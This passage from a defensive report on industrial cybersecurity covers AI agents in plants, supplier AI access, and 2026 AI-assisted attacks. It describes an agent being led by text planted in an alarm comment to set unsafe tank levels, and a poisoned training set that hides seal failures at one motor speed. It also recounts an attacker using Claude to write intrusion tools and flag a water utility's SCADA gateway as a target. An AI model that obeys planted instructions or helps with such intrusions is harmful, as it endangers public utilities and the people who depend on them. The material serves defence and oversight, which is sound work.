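Suppose the waterworks lets an agent choose the tank's set point, and engineers program the PLC to reject any value outside 40% to 80%. The agent normally chooses about 60%. Then an attacker convinces it, through text in an alarm comment, that the town will need extra water. After the PLC rejects the agent's request for 95%, it requests 79%, which the PLC accepts because 79% is within the limits.

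The limit has prevented an overflow, but the attacker has still changed how the plant runs. If the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, the spare room shrinks from 400 cubic metres to 210. That leaves less space for a surge of incoming water, and water may stay in the tank longer and lose chlorine. The control-room screen shows nothing wrong because all the readings are within limits.

The refused request was the best clue, so the PLC should report every refusal to an engineer, and the agent should lose write access until someone finds the cause. However, an attacker who knows the limits could request 79% from the start and avoid a refusal. The operator can catch this by comparing each request with the agent's past behaviour. If the agent has stayed between 55% and 65% for six months, a request for 79% should need approval even though the PLC would allow it. This check might still miss an attacker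 who raises the level by one point a week.

A series of permitted commands can also cause harm. An agent that alternates between 41% and 79% all day would wear out the pump without breaking the rule. The PLC therefore needs limits on how fast the set point may change and how many changes it accepts in a day.

A limit on the set point also restricts only the reported water level. If the level gauge reads 20 percentage points too low, a PLC that holds the reported level at 79% actually fills the tank to 99%. The float switch near the rim would still stop the pump, because it responds to the water itself.

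### Controls for agents that act

Operators should not give the agent an account on a safety instrumented system or a network path to one. The same applies to simpler safeguards such as float switches. Engineers also need to test these safeguards on the real equipment, since a switch that has rusted in place offers no protection.

Limits on commands belong in the PLC or in separate software between the agent and the plant. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, found that warnings in the prompt and a second language model acting as judge reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them. A limit written only in the agent's instructions would have the same weakness.

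An engineering assistant with permission to rewrite the PLC program can undermine the limits in it. The operator should therefore keep the limits in a protected part of the program that the assistant cannot edit. An agent that issues commands should not have permission to change code. Before each download to the PLC, an engineer should compare the new program with the approved one, checking limits, alarms and manual controls first.

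Someone other than the assistant should write the tests used to review its code, working from the original requirement. The simulation should record every scan and include failed sensors, power cuts, restarts and a switch to manual control. Engineers can ask the assistant for small blocks of code, since models make more mistakes in long programs and short ones are easier to check. A named engineer should then download the code to the controller, using an account the assistant cannot access.

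The agent should have read-only access by default, as veganmosfet recommends. When it needs to act, Lebert and colleagues favour credentials that the system issues just in time and only for the approved task. An approval for the waterworks could permit a set point of 65% for the next 20 minutes, provided both pumps are working. The software that delivers the command should check those conditions again immediately before it acts. Staff should also decide what the agent may remember and for how long, and an engineer should approve any stored fact about a sensor or a limit.

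Finally, the operator needs a tested way to remove the agent. Lebert and colleagues call for a kill switch that can stop an agent, cut its connections or halt its work. In a plant, a manipulated set point of 79% remains in the PLC after the software stops, so removal should also restore a set point that engineers chose in advance, cancel waiting commands and disable the agent's account. If the agent wrote code, staff need an offline copy of the last approved program, and a spare controller in case an attack destroys the original, as one did in a Forescout laboratory test.

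Someone on every shift must have the authority to order the removal. In a Booz Allen survey of more than 100 US federal IT and security leaders, 22% said it was unclear who was responsible for security incidents involving AI agents. The waterworks should practise it on a night shift as well as during office hours. Staff should then run the tank without the agent for several hours to check whether they can still choose safe set points.

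## Suppliers whose AI reaches into the plant

An operator can cancel its own agent's account at any time, but a supplier's AI is harder to control because it runs on the supplier's computers and often serves hundreds of customers through connections that stay open all year. An attacker who breaks into the supplier may be able to use all of those connections, as happened in August 2025 with an AI chat product for sales teams.

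### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites. Many customers linked Drift to Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and customer support. Each link relied on an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf. A program with a valid token normally needs no password or second login step.

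The security firm Mandiant dated the start of the intrusion at Salesloft to 22 March 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the attacker used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, to download files and add a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens customers had granted to Drift. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either system, or why it stored the tokens in the cloud.

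The thefts from customers ran from 8 to 18 August. In Google's advisory on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After copying customers' records, the attacker searched them for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but the site reported that only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September.

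Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed account of its case. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database on 12 August and spent several days studying its structure. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare used other logs to reconstruct what happened. The stolen text included 104 Cloudflare access tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

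Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until 23 August. Salesloft at first believed customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read a few email accounts, and advised customers to distrust every token connected to Drift. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

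### What carries over to industrial suppliers

The attacker in the Drift breach copied sales records, support cases and some email from business systems. Neither Salesloft nor Google reported any effect on industrial equipment. The attacker did not have to manipulate Drift's AI. AI mattered because a chat agent is more useful when it can reach a customer's data, and Salesloft held the tokens that gave Drift this access.

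A manufacturer that diagnoses its machines remotely may have access to hundreds of plants from one place, and an intruder who uses that access looks like the manufacturer doing its normal work. The manufacturer's support records may also contain passwords and configuration files that plant engineers sent while trying to fix a fault. The plant depends on the manufacturer to discover a breach and report it.

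A supplier that only receives a plant's readings can leak them, while one that can change settings can damage equipment. Remote changes to settings can also affect many sites. In an attack on French supermarkets in October 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*. According to Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), they forced the units to defrost continuously with a temperature setting of 50°C. The French government counted 700 affected supermarkets, Associated Press reports in *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026).

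AI played no known part in that attack, and France's cyber security agency traced it to a flaw in Danfoss software rather than to stolen supplier access. But an attacker who took over a supplier account with permission to change settings at 700 sites could do similar damage without needing such a flaw.

Some Drift customers could have limited their losses with simple measures. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a list of network addresses. The attacker used other addresses, so a rule accepting Drift's tokens only from the listed ones would probably have blocked the thefts. The rule might not have stopped an attacker working from inside Drift's own servers.

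### Four routes from a supplier to a plant

The most direct route into the plant is a supplier's standing access, which may be a permanent account, an open network tunnel or a cloud console for managing controllers. Claroty's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up* describes attacks on a cloud service that engineers use to program PLCs. Starting from one hacked PLC, the researchers took over the customer's cloud account. They also showed that an attacker with an engineer's stolen login could load new programs onto every connected PLC. The suppliers have fixed those flaws, which date from 2021, but a console of this kind still gives anyone who steals a valid login extensive control over the connected PLCs.

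Plant data can also leak from the supplier's cloud, or from a model trained on that data, without anyone entering the plant. CISA and its partner agencies warn in their joint guidance that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. They also warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders even when those orders conflict with the customer's interests.

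AI can arrive in an update to equipment the operator already owns. The joint guidance notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Claroty warns that a product with no cloud connection today may gain one at its next upgrade. Frequent updates make such changes easy to miss. *Breakout Questions*, a set of discussion prompts from Idaho National Laboratory, contrasts the traditional yearly update with a possible three a week, or about 156 a year. A plant could not test nearly that many if each test took several days. Operators should therefore ask suppliers to deliver security fixes separately from new features, so that staff can install the fixes quickly and take more time over the features.

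A legitimate product can carry an attacker's code if someone has tampered with its models or software components. LiteLLM is a free program that connects software to more than 100 language models. In March 2026, two malicious versions were available for download for about 40 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). They could steal cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from systems that installed them. A criminal group had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated processes downloaded and trusted, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

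The security company CloudSEK linked the stolen material to more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar names Thales, Deutsche Bahn and the US space and defence business of Airbus among them, and CPO Magazine lists the tractor maker John Deere. The figure counts organisations that may have been exposed, and the attackers did not necessarily break into all of them. Even a working cloud key may fall far short of giving an attacker control of a factory. But the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some stolen keys still worked nearly five months later, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

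There is a market for stolen keys to AI services. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have been harvesting these keys for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models on someone else's account. If a supplier's diagnostic service relied on a hijacked account, even a thief with no interest in industry could use up its usage allowance and leave plants without advice.

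### Why engineering records keep their value

Cloudflare could replace its 104 exposed tokens, which made the stolen copies useless, but an operator cannot do the same with a stolen network diagram. Plants keep equipment for decades and rarely change its layout, so a diagram from 2026 may still be mostly accurate in 2036.

Control logic is useful for the same reason. An intruder who reaches a PLC sees numbered inputs and outputs, and may not know which one drives a cooling pump. The PLC's program and the engineers' notes show this, as well as the limits at which alarms sound and the conditions that stop a machine. An attacker who has them can choose a harmful change that stays within the alarm limits, and may not need to experiment, which would give staff more chance to notice.

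An operator that learns of a leak can change network addresses, close unused connections and move critical controllers behind another firewall, but it can rarely afford to redesign the process. The best protection, as with the generator model, is therefore to export only the data that the supplier's model needs. The operator can also replace descriptive tag names with neutral codes and keep the key on site, so "emergency cooling pump 2" leaves the plant as "machine 14".

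### Contract terms and proof of compliance

The joint guidance lists six things that operators should seek from industrial suppliers. It gives less detail on how to check whether a supplier does what it promised. The last column of the table suggests evidence that an operator could ask for or collect itself.

| Term | What it should cover | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI features | Every AI feature, the data it reads and the settings it can change | A list for the installed version; no unexplained connections or functions when staff test an update |
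| SBOM and model hosting | Software components, the origin of each model and where it runs | A dated SBOM that matches the installed files; traffic that goes only to the agreed hosts |
| Notice of unsafe advice | A warning when the supplier finds that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | Examples of past notices; a yearly drill with a test notice |
| Limits on data use | Whether the supplier may train on plant data; location, routes, encryption and storage | Independent audits, deletion records and canary tokens |
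| Operation without a constant internet link | Which functions continue on site when the link is down | A disconnection test lasting several days |
| Right to switch AI off | Which features the operator can disable, and when | Staff switch the feature off themselves, then check that it stays off after an update |

Limits on data use are the hardest to verify, because copying leaves no mark on the original. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which Dragos put canary tokens, bait that alerts its owner when someone uses it, in two million prompts to AI services. Dragos found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping data. Dragos has a commercial interest in such findings, but customers can use the method themselves.

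An operator could put a login for a non-existent account in a support document that it sends to a supplier. Any attempt to use the login would alert the operator that someone has read the document and acted on it. The lack of an alert proves little, since a thief may never try the login, and a supplier could train a model on the document without triggering an alert. The operator should never use false sensor readings or repair instructions as bait, because they could mislead the people and models that maintain the machine.

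The term on unsafe advice covers a supplier's discovery that its AI can behave badly. The theft of Drift's tokens involved no bad advice, so operators need a separate clause on breaches at the supplier. Elsewhere, the joint guidance recommends setting out incident response in cloud contracts. A clause could require the supplier to telephone a named person within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has misused the supplier's access, even before it knows which customers are affected. Salesloft's website notice did not alert Cloudflare, which had no reason to connect the notice with its own systems.

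The guidance on internet access only tells operators to ask whether a supplier can work on site or without a continuous connection. A salesperson's yes is weak evidence, so operators should also test the equipment with the link down. The test should include a restart, because some products check their licence online at startup. Drift was offline for 11 days, so operators should know that they can run for at least two weeks without the supplier's service.

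Suppliers also have to keep disclosing changes after the contract is signed. In the first half of 2026, Salesloft announced three new subprocessors, including a chatbot provider. Subprocessors are outside companies that handle data for its services, one of which is Drift. A plant that approved its supplier's hosting arrangements in January could be sending data to different companies by June. The contract should give the plant advance notice of such changes and a chance to object or leave.

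### What an SBOM for AI can reveal

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when someone discovers a bad component. After the LiteLLM attack, an operator with up-to-date SBOMs could search them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and quickly find which products to investigate. Without them, it would have to ask every supplier and wait for answers.

CISA and its partners apply the same minimum contents to AI as to other software, and refer to G7 work on additional elements. For a diagnostic model, useful additions would include the name and version of any model it builds on, the datasets used to train it, the date of its last training run and the company that hosts it. The list should also give a hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file.

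An SBOM describes a product at one moment and may omit the tools that built it. It might therefore list LiteLLM but not the scanner attackers used to reach it. If the supplier hosts the model, the operator cannot calculate the model's hash and has to trust that the listed model is the one in use.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a model's components, but it cannot show that the model is free of planted behaviour. A model's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers set during training, and an SBOM does not explain their effects. For example, someone could corrupt a compressor maker's training data by labelling recordings of a failing seal as healthy whenever the motor runs at 82% of full speed. The finished model may then miss that failure at that speed. Its SBOM would still name the correct software and dataset. The file's hash would also match, because the maker calculated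 it after the corruption and a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since then.

Tests give better evidence about behaviour. The operator could run the model on recordings of past failures at many speeds and loads, without telling the maker which recordings it will use. This might reveal a broad weakness but could easily miss one that appears only at 82% of full speed. The compressor therefore also needs protection that does not rely on the model, such as a separate switch that stops the motor when vibration is too high.

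### A compressor maker's diagnostic model

Suppose a chemical plant has a large compressor whose maker offers remote diagnostics to 400 customers. The maker's model uses vibration, temperature, pressure and speed readings to estimate when seals and bearings will need replacing. The maker proposes a permanent network tunnel into the plant and a shared account for its engineers. With that account, the engineers could read the sensors and also change the compressor's settings.

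The plant can separate these two functions. The model only needs readings, which the plant can send out over a one-way link, as in the generator example. The maker's engineers need access only when they have to examine the controller or change something. The joint guidance recommends routing new remote connections through the plant's existing buffer zone or a jump host, a closely guarded computer that outside users must pass through. An access broker on that computer can store the controller's password and connect approved users without showing them the password.

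A repair might then proceed as follows.

1. The model reports rising vibration. A named engineer at the maker asks to read the controller's logs and change one alarm limit.
2. A plant engineer calls the maker back on a number recorded in the contract, then asks the control room whether the work is safe at that time.
3. The maker's engineer logs in with a second authentication step. The broker opens a connection to the compressor's controller, and to nothing else, for two hours.
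4. The plant engineer watches the session and can end it at any moment. The broker records the screen and every command, and stores the recording where the maker cannot delete it.
5. When the time is up, the broker closes the connection and changes the password. The plant engineer compares the controller's program and settings with the copies saved beforehand.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls the underlying principle "zero standing privilege", meaning no account keeps access rights between tasks. If the maker needs six two-hour sessions, its access is open for 12 hours a year instead of all 8,760. An attacker who steals the maker's credentials also has to persuade each of the 400 customers to open a session, rather than entering all their plants at once.

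The two-hour limit alone would not prevent theft or sabotage, since the attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in little more than three minutes. The restriction to one controller and the plant engineer's supervision do more to limit the damage. The recording helps afterwards, especially if an intruder tries to remove evidence, as the one at Cloudflare did.

The broker is also an attractive target because it holds passwords for many machines. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that the state-sponsored espionage group Silk Typhoon has targeted the credentials of companies that provide this kind of access management. The plant should keep the broker away from the safety instrumented system and be able to disconnect the broker physically. It should also deny the broker's supplier the kind of permanent access it refused the compressor maker.

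Approval takes time, and the delay may be expensive if the compressor fails at night. The plant could let the shift supervisor approve an emergency session that is read-only at first. The maker's engineer could start diagnosing the fault at once, but could not make changes until a plant engineer joined. The plant should test this arrangement at night, because staff who cannot reach anyone to approve a session will be tempted to leave the connection open permanently.

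These access controls don't prevent bad advice from a model that someone has altered in the maker's cloud, so the compressor needs the same local alarms and random inspections as the generator. If the maker offers an update that lets the model adjust the compressor's load by itself, the plant should assess the update as a new control system, because the one-way link would no longer be enough.

### Operators with little bargaining power

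A town waterworks cannot dictate terms to a global equipment manufacturer, and may depend on it for spare parts and repairs. The waterworks has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still choose another product. It should use that influence to get what it cannot provide for itself, above all prompt notice of a breach and an off switch for AI features.

Many other protections do not need the supplier's agreement. The waterworks can withhold network diagrams, watch for new connections after an update, and block the supplier's access until something needs repair. If it lacks the staff to run an access broker, it can put the supplier's modem on a switched power socket and keep a paper log of when someone turned it on and why. This removes standing access at very little cost, but it doesn't restrict what the supplier does once connected. The waterworks should first check that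 disconnecting the modem doesn't void the warranty or disable an alarm service.

Small operators such as waterworks could also agree on one questionnaire based on the six terms, share the answers and buy as a group. A manufacturer that would ignore a single town may respond to 30, and it needs to prepare the evidence only once. Legal duties on manufacturers also help, because they apply however small the customer is.

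If a supplier still refuses, the decision should depend on what the product can do. The waterworks might accept weak contract terms for a pump-monitoring service that only receives vibration readings over a one-way link, since the likely harm is limited to leaked readings and bad advice that staff can check. It should not accept the same terms for a product that needs a permanent connection to a PLC and has no off switch. A simple local vibration alarm would predict fewer failures, but nobody outside the plant could use it to control the pump.

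## Two 2026 campaigns in which attackers used AI against industrial systems

A waterworks that keeps its suppliers' AI away from its controllers can still be attacked with AI. The operator cannot restrict the attacker's AI or see its instructions, but it can learn from earlier campaigns. Two became public in 2026. At a Mexican water utility, investigators recovered the attacker's files, which show in detail how the attacker used commercial language models. In the United States, five government agencies warned of AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers but published very little of their evidence.

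### The intrusion in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

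The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and refine the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce structured reports in Spanish. Claude's main product was a 17,000-line Python script with 49 modules, for use after the attacker had entered a network. The modules mapped the network, collected passwords, opened databases and helped the attacker move from one machine to another, all with publicly documented techniques. When something failed, the attacker gave Claude the result and Claude revised the script. A separate program for controlling hacked computers went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days.

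The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway that passes data between plant equipment and business systems. Staff can also monitor and control equipment through the gateway's web page. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems, but Claude classified the server as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target.

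The gateway's login page required only a single password. Claude researched the vendor's documentation and compiled lists that combined default passwords with ones specific to the utility. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment or gained any view of the plant's operations.

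### What the model supplied

The model's recognition of the gateway matters most to industrial operators, although calling it "unprompted" can overstate the model's independence. The attacker had asked for a broad search of the network, and a list of its valuable machines would reasonably include a SCADA gateway. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary for the US water sector, makes the narrower claim that nobody had explicitly told the model to find OT.

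Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked. Someone who breaks into office networks to steal records might not recognise the name of an industrial gateway, or might see no reason to spend time on it. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that attackers who know IT far outnumber those who know OT. If models routinely direct IT attackers to plants, operators will face more attempts, even if those attempts are no more skilful.

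Dragos estimates that Claude cut the time needed to develop the tools from days or weeks to hours. It also says Claude identified the gateway within hours, and that mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer. These estimates come from a company that sells OT monitoring, and there was no comparison with an attacker working through the same network without AI.

AI can produce a better list of likely passwords, but as the failed guesses show, such a list is of little use against a random password. Twelve random letters and digits allow about 3 × 10²¹ combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 100 billion years. But a strong password would not have stopped an attacker who stole it, and the gateway was reachable from the office network. An operator in this position should move the gateway into the buffer zone between IT and OT, let only a few named machines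 connect to it, and require a second login step.

Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. These measures may stop one attacker for a while, but operators cannot rely on AI companies to catch the next intrusion, because attackers can open new accounts or run a downloadable model on private computers.

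### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency released advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes attackers who use AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The most targeted sectors are critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The defence industry uses the same controllers and could also become a target.

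The listed targets are the S7-200, S7-300, S7-400, S7-1200 and S7-1500 product lines. They include the S7-1500 F-series safety controllers, so an intruder may also reach the system meant to limit the damage.

The attackers first search internet scanning services, which keep records of connected devices, for controllers with outdated software or weak protection. Some of these controllers still have default passwords or no password. The AI-written scripts use Snap7, an open-source library for communicating with S7 controllers. They can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program.

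The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The disguise is good because real monitoring software also uses S7comm, Siemens' communication protocol, to read values from the controller. An analyst who finds such a script on a plant computer may think an engineer or supplier installed it. On the network, the script's read requests can look like ordinary ones.

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that the attackers read and write data blocks, the areas of memory where a controller keeps its working values. For example, an attacker who reads a waterworks controller once a minute for a week might see that one number rises and falls with the town's water use, and that the pump starts whenever that number reaches a certain value. The number is probably the tank level and the value is probably the set point, which the attacker could later change with a single write.

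### What the agencies infer and what they omit

Based on the pattern of behaviour, the agencies assess that the activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" in preparation for disrupting physical processes. The same reads and writes could come from people testing their tools with no particular plan, and the agencies list capability testing as one possible purpose of the work on data blocks. SecurityWeek observed that the advisory mentions no high-impact attacks.

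The advisory names no attacker or victim and gives no count of affected plants. The agencies do not say whether any write changed a running process, which model the attackers used, or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. An AI company's records of the attackers' requests would be strong evidence, but the style of the code would be weak evidence, because people also write tidy, heavily commented scripts. In Monterrey, by contrast, investigators could examine the attacker's material directly.

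The agencies may have sources they cannot reveal. When Greig (2026) asked for more information for *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks on critical ...*, several agencies referred questions to the White House and NSA, which had not replied by publication. *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, from the security company Tenable, adds that the agencies identify no individual software flaw, so no single patch would solve the problem. The page names no group, but Tenable promised to update it if an attribution became available.

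Industry has not publicly confirmed the advisory's claims either. Siemens told Cybersecurity Dive that it had not identified "increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in its industrial products. Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence for two groups that share security information, one in IT and one in food and agriculture, said members had not reported any specific attacks. These statements are weak evidence against the advisory, because an owner who does not know that a controller is online is unlikely to notice someone reading its memory. Siemens added a reference to the advisory to its own security bulletin on 21 August, with advice on updates, firewalls and passwords.

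### Disruption without any known use of AI

Other attackers were disrupting American water utilities that summer. TechInformed describes a July alert in which the FBI and EPA said that utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks on internet-facing Rockwell Automation controllers. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. By early August, reports put the number of affected states at 12 or more, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*.

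In Plymouth, Minnesota, a city of about 80,000 people, IT staff stopped the attack by disconnecting cellular equipment at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and crews kept the system running by hand. State officials said the confirmed Minnesota cases did not affect drinking water quality, but CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation elsewhere in the campaign.

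US authorities suspect attackers linked to Iran. An advisory from April had already described an Iranian-affiliated group that used manufacturers' own engineering software to manipulate readings and copy project files. None of these accounts describes a role for AI, and AI played no known part in the October attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets. Among the attacks in this section, only those with no known AI involvement have confirmed physical effects. An operator with a controller on the open internet should disconnect it before spending money on defences specifically against AI-assisted attacks.

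### Speed and expertise

The two campaigns differ in what the attackers used AI for and in how much outsiders can verify.

| | Monterrey | Siemens S7 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by AI | Planning, writing tools, spotting the gateway, processing data | Writing and revising scripts |
| Public evidence of AI use | Dragos' analysis of more than 350 artifacts | A statement by the agencies |
| Weakness targeted | A single-password login, reachable from the office network | Exposed controllers, old software, poor passwords |
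| Known effect on OT | None; the password guesses failed | Reads and writes of controller memory; no reported disruption |

In both campaigns, AI saved the attackers time and reduced the expertise they needed, but neither involved a new technique for attacking industrial systems. The attackers guessed passwords, searched for exposed devices and used a public software library.

It is hard to say how much expertise AI replaced in the Siemens campaign. Tenable argues that writing working scripts for S7comm used to require specialised knowledge of the protocol. But Snap7 already handles much of the protocol, so a competent programmer with no industrial background could probably have learnt to use it. AI would help that person less than someone who cannot program at all. AI-written scripts contain errors, such as using a library for another manufacturer's controllers, but an attacker who can try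 repeatedly against an exposed device can have the model correct these errors.

There is no evidence in either case that AI supplied the plant-specific knowledge that attackers can get from stolen engineering records. Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security testing company Frenos, told Greig that reconnaissance is the first half of such an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". That is plausible for a crude attack, since overwriting values at random requires little understanding, but making a harmful change that stays within the alarm limits requires much more.

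Dragos and the agencies describe the danger in very different tones. Dragos warns against hype. It has not seen autonomous AI compromise and disrupt infrastructure in its investigations of real intrusions, and it finds that current models do not provide new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" for such attacks and stress that the threat is "not a theoretical risk".

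Dragos and the agencies can both be right, because Dragos is discussing whether AI attacks plants by itself or invents new methods, while the agencies are discussing people who use AI against badly protected controllers. But the agencies publish no figures to support the word "dramatically". Dragos gives more detail, from a single intrusion, and published its assessment three months before the advisory. Laboratory tests are a better guide to what models could do than these two campaigns, in which the attackers relied on familiar methods.

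### Watching who talks to a controller

The monitoring advice in AA26-231A is more useful than its account of the attackers because it applies whether or not AI wrote the scripts. The table lists the main signals, why normal work rarely produces them, and how an attacker might avoid them.

| Signal | Why it is unusual | How an attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A connection from a machine that is not an approved engineering workstation | Few machines need to reach a controller | Take over an approved machine |
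| A write outside the agreed change window, or a configuration change without a work order | Engineers plan changes in advance | Wait for the window |
| Contact with one address after another, or repeated attempts with varied settings | Staff and their software already know the addresses | Scan slowly, or find the address elsewhere |
| Snap7 or an unfamiliar monitoring program on a plant computer | Plant computers run a fairly fixed set of programs | Use another library, or run the script from outside |
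| A connection from an unexpected country | Suppliers and integrators use known locations | Rent a server nearby |

A model can rewrite a script every hour so that antivirus software never scans the same file twice. But the script still has to connect to the controller from some machine at some time, and it has to send a write command to change anything. Rules about connections and writes check for those actions, regardless of who wrote the code or how often it changes. These rules also have no training data for an attacker to poison, unlike the detectors tested at the water treatment testbed.

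The rules have to fit normal work. In a waterworks, control-room operators may change a set point through the SCADA server at three in the morning, and a rule against all writes outside the change window would raise an alarm each time. The waterworks could instead allow set-point changes from the SCADA server at any hour and raise an alarm for writes from any machine not on the approved list. Changes to the controller's program would need both an approved workstation and an open work order. A two-hour weekly change window covers about 1.2% of the week, so an attacker who doesn't know the schedule will probably miss it.

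The agencies also suggest looking for connection patterns typical of scripts rather than people. A SCADA server is automated too and may poll a controller every five seconds, so staff should first record the normal pattern of each approved machine. It is then worth calling the control room if a new machine starts polling or a familiar one reads areas of memory it has never used before.

An attacker who takes over the engineering workstation and waits for a change window can defeat the two strongest signals. The work order then becomes the best check. After every window, an engineer can compare the controller's program with the approved copy and check any differences against the work order. If the order permits a new timer value for one pump but the program shows two changes, the second needs an explanation.

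A firewall between IT and OT will not record a hacked computer inside the control network connecting to a controller on the same network, so Dragos urges operators to monitor traffic within the control network as well as at its edge. Many older controllers keep few records of their own, so a separate device that receives a copy of the traffic may hold the only record of such a connection. Like other detection tools in a control network, this device should only raise alarms.

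The same approach could have exposed the attacker in Monterrey before any contact with a controller. Large-scale password guessing against a gateway produces a burst of failed logins, probably from a machine that has no reason to use the gateway. An alarm after the tenth failure could detect the guessing without identifying the tool used.

### Connections the operator does not know about

A system integrator is a company that assembles and programs control systems from other firms' equipment. Integrators and maintenance companies often need remote access to the controllers they look after. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that operators who use these companies may not realise that their systems are exposed.

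This could happen when an integrator fits a cellular modem beside a pump controller so that its engineers can correct the program remotely, then leaves the modem in place after the project ends. The modem's traffic bypasses the operator's firewall, so the firewall has no record of it, and the official network diagram still shows the controller as isolated. Meanwhile, a scanning service may have found the controller and listed it publicly.

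An integrator that builds many sites the same way can repeat a mistake at each of them. According to TechInformed, investigators of the July attacks found similarities in the network setups that outside companies had supplied to several victims. An attacker who finds one way in could therefore reuse it at the integrator's other customers. Proctor told Greig the agencies acknowledge that most users of controllers do not know they are exposed. The advisory says only that owners "may not realize" it and does not estimate how many are affected.

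The agencies ask operators to share the advisory with their integrators and request the same protections. These include current software, controller passwords, write protection, multi-factor authentication for remote access, and a block on outside traffic to port 102, which S7comm uses. Operators should also ask for a written list of every remote connection, including who uses and pays for it.

That list may be incomplete, so staff should also check the site. They can look up the operator's own internet addresses in a scanning service to see which devices appear there, and the lookup sends no traffic to delicate old controllers. But it can miss a cellular modem, which normally uses an address belonging to the phone company. The modem may appear on the operator's phone bills, unless the integrator pays for it. The surest method is to open the cabinets, follow the cables and compare what is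 there with the network diagram.

When staff find an unknown modem, they should ask the control room what depends on it before they unplug it. A remote pumping station may use that modem to report its alarms, so if they unplug it, someone may have to visit the site regularly until the operator can install a safer connection. Engineers should then check the controller's program and settings against the approved copy.

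## Laboratory tests of AI attacks on industrial equipment

Laboratory tests let researchers see how far AI could get in attacking a plant, because they can choose the target, push a model to its limit and record every step. Three companies that sell security products or services have published such tests. Two of the results seem hard to reconcile. In one test, a model needed days of expert help to take over a single controller. In the other, models crossed a whole mock factory, one of them in minutes.

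### An AI system in an industrial security competition

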